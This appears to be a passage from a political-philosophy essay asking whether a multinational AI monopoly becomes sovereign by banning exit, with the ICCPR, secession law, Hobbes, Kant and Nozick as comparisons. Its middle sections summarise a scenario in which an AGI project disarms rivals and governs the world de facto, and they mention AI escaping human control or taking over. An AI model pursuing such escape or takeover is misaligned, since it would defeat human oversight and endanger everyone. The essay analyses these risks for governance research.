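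For the same reason, it would not give anyone the power to stop frontier development everywhere. Before pausing, each company would have to consider what its competitors might do, and a government could restrain only the companies within its reach. Bostrom accepts that China might continue with its own projects even if it owned a large stake in American ones. He expects shared ownership only to make such projects marginally less urgent.

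Foreign owners would also depend on the host country's promises. The United States could seize a company once its system became valuable enough, or restrict what it sold abroad. Bostrom proposes making seizure harder by placing some data centres in other countries and giving influential investors a reason to defend their property. Courts and businesses would be familiar with these protections, but the protections would face the same pressure as a treaty if AI became the main source of military power.

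In one version of the model, a single company would develop frontier AI, and governments could help it by denying chips to its competitors. That version would be close to a monopoly, and a rival that obtained chips could undo it. A version with several companies accepts the competition that MAGIC was meant to prevent. This second version is better if a monopoly would soon break up anyway, because regulation and shared ownership could still work with more than one developer. But if racing is as dangerous as advocates of a monopoly fear, it leaves the main danger in place.

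## Is forbidding exit a mark of sovereignty?

The claim that an AI monopoly would become sovereign over its members if it forbade them to leave depends on four premises:

1. A treaty body has authority over its members only because they continue to consent to it.
2. A member that cannot withdraw its consent does not continue to consent.
3. A body that binds its members and enforces its rules without their continuing consent rules by its own authority.
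4. Final authority of this kind is sovereignty.

If all four are true, a monopoly that forbids exit is a government, whatever its charter calls it.

The first premise is the easiest to doubt. Under ordinary treaty law, a treaty binds a state because the state ratified it, even if a later government regrets doing so. The parties to the Washington Naval Treaty could not leave for about 14 years, and they remained sovereign throughout. A defender could reply that those governments gave up their freedom to leave for a known period, while a permanent ban on exit binds governments not yet elected. This reply makes the premise at least plausible for treaties with no end date.

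### Hobbes and Kant on leaving

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave the classic account of irrevocable consent. He imagined people without a government, in constant danger from one another, who agree to obey a single person or assembly, the sovereign. Each person makes this agreement with every other, and the sovereign is not a party to it. The sovereign therefore cannot break it, so no subject can claim that a breach has released him. Hobbes concluded that subjects may not change their government without its permission.

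Hobbes thought an alliance between states was valid only until one of them had good reason to distrust another, because no power stands above the allies to make them keep their word. He held that subjects could also be freed from their duty to obey, but only once the sovereign could no longer protect them.

Immanuel Kant drew a similar contrast in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). In section 61 he describes a congress of states as a voluntary coalition that its members can dissolve at any time, unlike a federation such as that of the American states, which its members cannot dissolve because it has a constitution. Lincoln had to defend the same view of the United States in 1861. In section 54 Kant adds that an alliance of states must have no sovereign authority and that its members must be able to renounce it.

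Hobbes and Kant, like Lincoln, start from a body that is already sovereign and infer that its members cannot leave. The argument about an AI monopoly runs in the opposite direction, from a ban on leaving to sovereignty, so neither philosopher quite supports it. Kant contrasts a congress that members can dissolve with a federation that has a constitution, but this contrast would justify inferring sovereignty from the ban only if every association of states were one or the other.

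According to Kleingeld's *Approaching Perpetual Peace*, Kant defended a voluntary league of states as a first step, but his ideal was a world federation with the power to enforce its laws, provided that states joined it willingly. Many of his readers have found the league too weak. Dodson, quoted in *International Right and Kant's World-Federation*, objects that no state can count on the others' protection if each may exempt itself "as it sees fit".

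The members of an AI monopoly would have the same worry, because each would give up its own programme on the understanding that the others had too. Dodson's objection is a good practical reason to forbid exit, but it shows only that a league needs a ban on leaving to work well. Such a ban might not turn the league into a government. Kleingeld points out that most critics who want Kant's federation to have coercive power would still let states join and secede freely, which she considers inconsistent.

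### A treaty that no state may leave

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty of 1966, shows that a treaty can forbid exit without creating a ruler. Only North Korea has tried to leave it. North Korea joined in 1981, and its second compliance report was due in 1987. According to Evatt (1998), *Democratic People's Republic of Korea and the ICCPR*, it still had not sent the report ten years later, after 17 reminders.

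On 21 August 1997 a UN panel of human rights experts adopted a resolution on North Korea by 13 votes to 9. The resolution cited allegations of mass internment and called on the government to send its overdue report and to let its people leave the country. North Korea had warned that it would withdraw from the Covenant if the resolution passed. Two days after the vote, its foreign minister wrote to the UN Secretary-General to announce the withdrawal.

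In the letter, published in the United Nations' *Notification de la République populaire démocratique de Corée* (1997), North Korea called the withdrawal an act of self-defence that no international rule or procedure could restrict. It did not object to the Covenant itself and promised to keep respecting the rights in it. In October it demanded that the UN declare the resolution void. As with its 1993 notice under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it was threatening to leave to get something else.

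The UN's lawyers replied that North Korea could not leave. The Covenant has no withdrawal clause, so they applied Article 56 of the Vienna Convention and found nothing in the parties' intentions or the nature of the treaty that implied a right to leave. The Covenant lets a state withdraw its acceptance of one optional complaints procedure, and a protocol negotiated at the same time has its own exit clause, so the drafters had evidently considered withdrawal and chosen not to allow it from the Covenant as a whole. The Secretary-General concluded that North Korea could leave only if all the other parties, about 140 states, agreed.

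The UN Human Rights Committee, the independent experts who monitor the Covenant, reached the same conclusion. Its *General Comment 26 (61)* adds that the rights in the Covenant belong to the people of a territory. They keep those rights if their government changes or their country breaks up, so a government cannot end them by withdrawing. An advocate of an AI monopoly could similarly defend a ban on exit by arguing that the AI treaty protects everyone whom a dangerous system might kill and that no single government may give up that protection.

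A state therefore could not leave the Covenant, but nobody could make it comply either. North Korea eventually sent its second report in 2000, and in July 2001 its delegates appeared before the UN Human Rights Committee for the first time in more than 17 years. The Committee raised allegations of torture and recommended that North Korea let independent inspectors into its prisons, but it had no means of sending them. In its *Concluding Observations of the Human Rights Committee, Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2001), the Committee asked for the next report by 1 January 2004. The UN Human Rights Council (2013) listed that report as overdue since 2004.

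The ban on exit still had some effect on a government that took the law seriously. In 1987 the Committee decided two discrimination cases against the Netherlands that would have required considerable changes to Dutch social security law. Evatt recounts that the Dutch government considered leaving the Covenant but took no further action after receiving legal advice that it could not. The Covenant bound the Netherlands, but it would be strange to call the Committee, a body of 18 experts in Geneva, sovereign over the country.

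Forbidding exit therefore does not by itself make a body sovereign. The argument's third premise fails if the body cannot enforce its rules. Kant's contrast is also incomplete, because the Covenant is an agreement that its members cannot leave at will, yet it is not the constitution of a federation.

The UN's reasoning also bears on AI treaties with no withdrawal clause, such as the one proposed for MAGIC. The lawyers cited an early draft of the Vienna Convention that let states leave alliances, trade agreements and treaties on technical cooperation, which are temporary by nature, but not treaties that set general rules of international law. An AI monopoly would set a rule for the whole world, but it would also be a technical project. Some proposals are explicitly temporary, such as MacAskill's interim terms and the MIRI draft, which is meant to last only until developers can build superintelligence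 safely. A member that wanted to leave an AI treaty with no withdrawal clause would have a better case than North Korea had, but probably still a weak one, because a single departure could defeat the treaty's purpose.

### Governments that let their parts secede

A ban on exit is not necessary for sovereignty either. Canada, the United Kingdom and Ethiopia are sovereign states, and each allows secession in some form.

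In a 1995 referendum, about 49.4% of Quebec voters supported becoming sovereign. The Canadian government then asked the Supreme Court whether Quebec could leave on its own. In the 1998 Secession Reference, the court ruled that neither Canadian nor international law gave Quebec that right, but that if a clear majority voted to secede on a clear question, the rest of Canada would have to negotiate in good faith. The court left it to politicians to decide what counted as clear. In 2000 Parliament passed a law letting the House of Commons judge both the question and the majority. Secession would still require a constitutional amendment.

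The British government agreed in 2012 to let Scotland hold an independence referendum and promised to respect the result. In September 2014, Scotland voted to stay by about 55% to 45%. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the Scottish Parliament could not hold another referendum without the UK Parliament's consent.

Article 39 of Ethiopia's 1995 constitution gives each of the country's "nations, nationalities and peoples" an unconditional right to secede. If two-thirds of a group's legislature votes to leave, the federal government must organise a referendum within three years. If a majority votes in favour, the federal government must transfer its powers and divide its assets. No group has yet left under Article 39.

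Canada and the United Kingdom both let a part of the country leave, but national institutions decide whether and on what terms. That fits easily with the idea that control over exit is connected to sovereignty. Ethiopia is harder to fit, because its constitution lets a departing people make the decision itself. This is consistent with Article 8, which places sovereignty in the nations, nationalities and peoples, not the federal government. In practice, the federal government would run the referendum and control the army, so a group trying to leave could not be sure of getting the vote the constitution promises.

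### The final say, and the power to enforce it

These examples suggest a better version of the argument, in which a body is sovereign over its members if it has the final say over whether they may leave and can enforce its decision. It has the final say if no one else can lawfully overrule it on exit. This includes the power to change the withdrawal clause, decide whether a member has met the clause's conditions and settle disputes about the clause. It can enforce its decision if it can make a member keep obeying after the member announces that it is leaving.

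| Arrangement | Who has the final say over exit | Power to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | All the parties together | None |
| Euratom since 2009 | The departing member | None |
| Canada | Canadian legislatures, by constitutional amendment | Courts, police and army |
| United Kingdom | Parliament at Westminster | Courts, police and army |
| Ethiopia | On paper, the departing people | Federal army |
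| MIRI draft, for most members | The United States and China | American and Chinese forces |
| MIRI draft, for the United States and China | Each for itself | Weak |

This version is consistent with the view of the German constitutional judges, who treated a member's freedom to leave the European Union as evidence that it was still sovereign. It also fits *Texas v. White*, in which a national court decided whether Texas had left the United States, four years after the national army had ended the secession by force.

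Testing for sovereignty by asking whether a body can forbid exit is close to circular, since sovereignty means final authority, but the test identifies which decision to examine. A member's obedience to the body's other decisions is voluntary in the end if it can escape them all by leaving, and stops being voluntary if the body can forbid it to leave. The European Union has a large budget and thousands of rules but fails the test because its members can decide for themselves to leave.

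Of the cases in the table, the test is weakest for Ethiopia, which is plainly a sovereign state even though, on paper, its federal government does not have the final say. Either sovereignty lies with Ethiopia's peoples, as its constitution states, or the test has to go by actual power rather than the text. Actual power seems the better guide, since the Soviet constitution also included a right to secede for decades when no republic could have used it.

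### The test on the MIRI draft

Under the MIRI draft, smaller members would keep the right to leave only for as long as the United States and China allowed it. Article XV lets members withdraw "in exercising [their] national sovereignty", which seems to leave the final say with each member, but the two governments, as the Executive Council, could amend that article.

Abolishing the right to withdraw might not even be necessary. Scher and colleagues write that all the parties would regard a state that withdrew as having given up its right to AI infrastructure. If withdrawal also brought the threat of force, a member could resign formally but could never escape the rule in practice. When a rule covers only one activity, practical exit is what matters, because a state gains little by resigning if it must still obey the rule.

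The Council's other powers support the same conclusion. It would judge whether a member had broken the agreement, and it could then order the member to hand over AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend an attack. If it ordered a challenge inspection, the member would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. A member would face at most 20 such inspections a year, unless the Council raised the limit. Members could not appeal the Council's decisions to a court.

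Smaller members would therefore be under something close to sovereign authority, at least over advanced AI. The United States and China would not be, because each has a veto and neither could easily force the other to stay. The draft would give these two governments joint authority over everyone else's AI for as long as they agreed. They could not amend Article XV during a dispute with each other, so a smaller member's right to leave would be safest then.

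The draft differs from a government in that it lets any member use force on its own, whereas a government normally reserves force to itself. Scher and colleagues accept that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it considers necessary for its security. A country that several others may attack on their own judgement is closer to being in Hobbes's state of nature than to being a citizen under the law.

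Exempting Article XV from amendment would give smaller members back the final say over formal exit. Drafters could not do the same for practical exit without abandoning the agreement's purpose, and this is true of any AI monopoly.

### Whether control of one activity is government

The Council would still decide only about AI. It would not tax anyone, run schools, try murderers or command a police force. Final authority over one activity is much less than final authority over a population. If controlling one dangerous activity were enough to make a body sovereign, every strong arms control body would count as a government. Britain remained a state during the decades when Euratom owned its civil plutonium.

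Hobbes thought that one power could be decisive if the others depended on it. He argued that if a sovereign gave away control of the army, his power to judge disputes would be useless because he could no longer enforce his judgments. The objection that authority over a single activity does not amount to sovereignty therefore depends on the activity. If military and economic power came to depend on frontier AI, a body with final authority over it might not need any other power to be sovereign.

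Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how this could happen. It assumes that developers can make an AGI follow the goals they choose. Whoever runs the first project to build AGI then has to decide whose instructions it follows, and the obvious choice is the project's own governing board. If AGI can rapidly improve AI, it may soon lead to superintelligence and give the project an enormous lead over everyone else. The project might automate more than 99% of the economy, quickly build its own army, disarm other powers without a fight and prevent anyone else from developing superintelligence. It would then be a de facto world government, even though no one had appointed it.

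Forethought calls this scenario speculative and presents it as one possibility among several. Progress might run into bottlenecks, competitors might catch up quickly, or the AI might escape human control. The scenario requires fast progress that lasts a long time and depends little on outsiders. The note includes no estimate of how likely such progress is.

A multinational project may be more likely to end up governing the world than a national one. If one country led, others could threaten war or withhold chipmaking parts until it shared the system. This would be harder against a project that already included the main military powers and the whole chip supply chain. An AI monopoly would deliberately include both, which would remove some of the outside checks on its power.

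Forethought nevertheless prefers a project with several governments, because they can check one another from inside. It illustrates this with a simple model in which any democratic leader has a 20% chance of having authoritarian impulses, and *n* leaders would have to cooperate to turn the project into an autocracy. The chance that all of them have such impulses is 0.2*ⁿ*, or 0.16% for four leaders.

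The model assumes that the risks are independent, which seems too optimistic. The prospect of controlling superintelligence might tempt several leaders at once, and countries often elect authoritarian leaders around the same time. The value of *n* also depends on the voting rules. In MacAskill's draft, the United States could take most decisions alone, so for those decisions *n* is 1 and the chance returns to 20%. The allies would still have the divided weights and perhaps the kill switches as a check.

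In this scenario, a right to withdraw would lose its effect once the project succeeded, even if no one repealed it. An ally could give notice and get its money back, but the project would still decide what that ally could do. A member that doubted the project would have to leave before it succeeded, when the member would know least about whether its doubts were justified. The monopoly could thus gain the final say over exit without ever forbidding members to leave.

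The scenario applies much less to the MIRI draft, which has no laboratory. Its Council could stop others from building superintelligence but would have none of its own with which to run their economies or disarm them. The objection from a single activity is therefore fairly strong in the case of a halt. It is weaker in the case of MAGIC or MacAskill's project, which would own the technology that everyone else had given up. Even then, the objection fails only if AI progress is as fast and as concentrated as Forethought's scenario requires.

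A reader of Forethought's note on the forum LessWrong raised a more basic concern, that AGI leads to AI takeover even if developers make it obedient. If so, every member of the monopoly would lose the final say, including those that controlled the board.

### Outsiders and Nozick's independents

A holdout state never consented to the monopoly, so an argument about withdrawing consent cannot apply to it. The monopoly needs some other justification for forbidding the holdout to train frontier AI. The power to stop the holdout is also not enough to make the monopoly its sovereign. Israel and the United States did not become Iran's government when they bombed its nuclear sites, because a government gives regular orders that people generally obey.

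Hobbes held that a person who rejects the sovereign chosen by the majority must either submit or remain in the earlier state of war, in which anyone may kill him without injustice. The MIRI draft puts holdouts in a similar position, though it requires attacks to be necessary and proportionate.

The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave a gentler answer in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined people without a government who hire private agencies to protect their rights. One agency becomes dominant in an area, but a few "independents" refuse to join and insist on punishing anyone who wrongs them. Their methods may be unreliable, so they may punish innocent clients of the agency. Nozick argued that the agency may forbid the independents to use risky methods against its clients, provided it compensates the independents for the disadvantage. The cheapest way to compensate them is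 usually to give them the agency's protection.

Nozick was writing about people, not states, and Forethought's account of world government does not use his argument, so extending it to AI is speculative. Still, the resemblance is close. Holdout states correspond to the independents, a monopoly to the dominant agency, training a frontier system to the risky act, and shared benefits to the compensation. Nozick would let the monopoly forbid something to a state that had signed nothing, which the law of treaties would not. But he would not let it do whatever it liked to an outsider, as Hobbes would.

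Nozick thought that only some prohibitions require compensation. In his view, people may forbid someone with epilepsy to drive if they compensate him for the disadvantage, because driving is a normal part of life and losing it is a real hardship. But they owe nothing to someone they stop from playing Russian roulette on unwilling strangers.

Much depends on whether training frontier AI is more like playing roulette with other people's lives or more like driving. MIRI would presumably say roulette, given its fear of human extinction. Its draft fits that view, since it forbids training by members as well as outsiders and offers holdouts no compensation. An AI monopoly cannot take this position as easily, because if training is roulette, its own laboratory should stop too. If the laboratory can train safely enough to be worth the risk, training is more like driving, and the monopoly owes something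 to the states it excludes.

The monopoly could answer that its laboratory is much safer than anyone else's, just as most people can drive more safely than someone who has seizures. This may be true. Nozick's epileptic driver loses the right to drive for that reason, but he also gets compensation.

### Whether shared benefits would be enough

Nozick required compensation only for the ways a prohibition leaves someone worse off than other people in ordinary life. Someone forbidden to drive should get help with taxi fares, for example, but nothing for the lost pleasure of driving. By this standard, a monopoly would owe a holdout enough to keep it from falling behind member countries, rather than the full value of the frontier system the holdout might have built.

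MacAskill's benefits would partly compensate outsiders. If the project paid out $1 trillion in a year, Brazil would receive roughly $7.50 per person, which would compensate for little. Access to the project's models might be worth far more. It resembles the protection that Nozick's agency gives to independents, because the monopoly would supply a service it had stopped outsiders from producing themselves. But the access would have to be good enough. If members used the best models to design drugs and run factories while outsiders received a restricted version, the outsiders would fall further behind each year.

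Money and models would not make up for a loss of security. India stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty because of its concern about China, not a lack of electricity, and no payment would have removed that concern. A state that gave up the chance to build frontier AI would depend on the monopoly's promise not to use such systems against it, and under MacAskill's draft, a holdout that resisted the ban could lose that promise. Nozick's independent would be in a similar position if the agency protected him only as long as he never complained.

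Forethought's note gives a practical reason for the project to treat outsiders well. Countries that expected the project to govern the world might steal its models, take shortcuts on safety to catch up, or attack its data centres. Forethought therefore recommends major benefits for outsiders and credible reassurance about their sovereignty, although it is reluctant to give authoritarian governments much formal power. Such reassurance would be hard to make credible, because a project with superintelligence could break its promises and nobody could punish it.

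Nozick also used this argument to explain how a state could arise without anyone agreeing to create one. Once the dominant agency decides who may use force and protects everyone in its area, including the independents, it has become a minimal state. A monopoly that decided who could develop AI and protected outsiders as compensation might likewise become a government over countries that had never joined it, a consequence its advocates may not welcome. Treating those countries fairly would make its rule more acceptable, but it would still be governing them.

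### Objections to the comparison

In the 1780s, according to Kleingeld, Kant supported a strict analogy between people and states. He later rejected the idea that states may be forced into a union as people may be forced into a state. He argued that people without a government may force others either to join them in a state or to keep away, because even a bad state is better than lawlessness. But states already have laws, so a powerful group that forces a state into a larger union may destroy rights that the state's citizens already have. It also overrides their freedom to govern themselves, even if it means well.

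Kant's objection is strongest against forcing a holdout state to join. It is weaker against a ban on one dangerous activity, because the ban leaves the state's other laws in place and a country's right to govern itself does not obviously include the right to endanger everyone else. But the objection gets stronger as the ban extends to more activities. To enforce a limit on training, outsiders might have to inspect a country's data centres, restrict its research and watch its engineers, and its citizens would have had no vote on any of it.

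Nozick's account also assumes that the dominant agency is more reliable than the people it restrains. An AI monopoly's reliability is unproven because nobody has run one, and its members would have an interest in judging other countries' projects dangerous. Some of Nozick's independents might well have fairer procedures than a member that attacked alone under the MIRI draft.

The monopoly would also set the compensation itself, as MacAskill's project would through its votes on good standing. An outsider that thought its share too small could complain, but it could not switch to another supplier or build its own system. An independent tribunal with power to set the payment would solve this problem. The monopoly would then answer to a higher authority, at least on this question, and so would not be fully sovereign over the states outside it.
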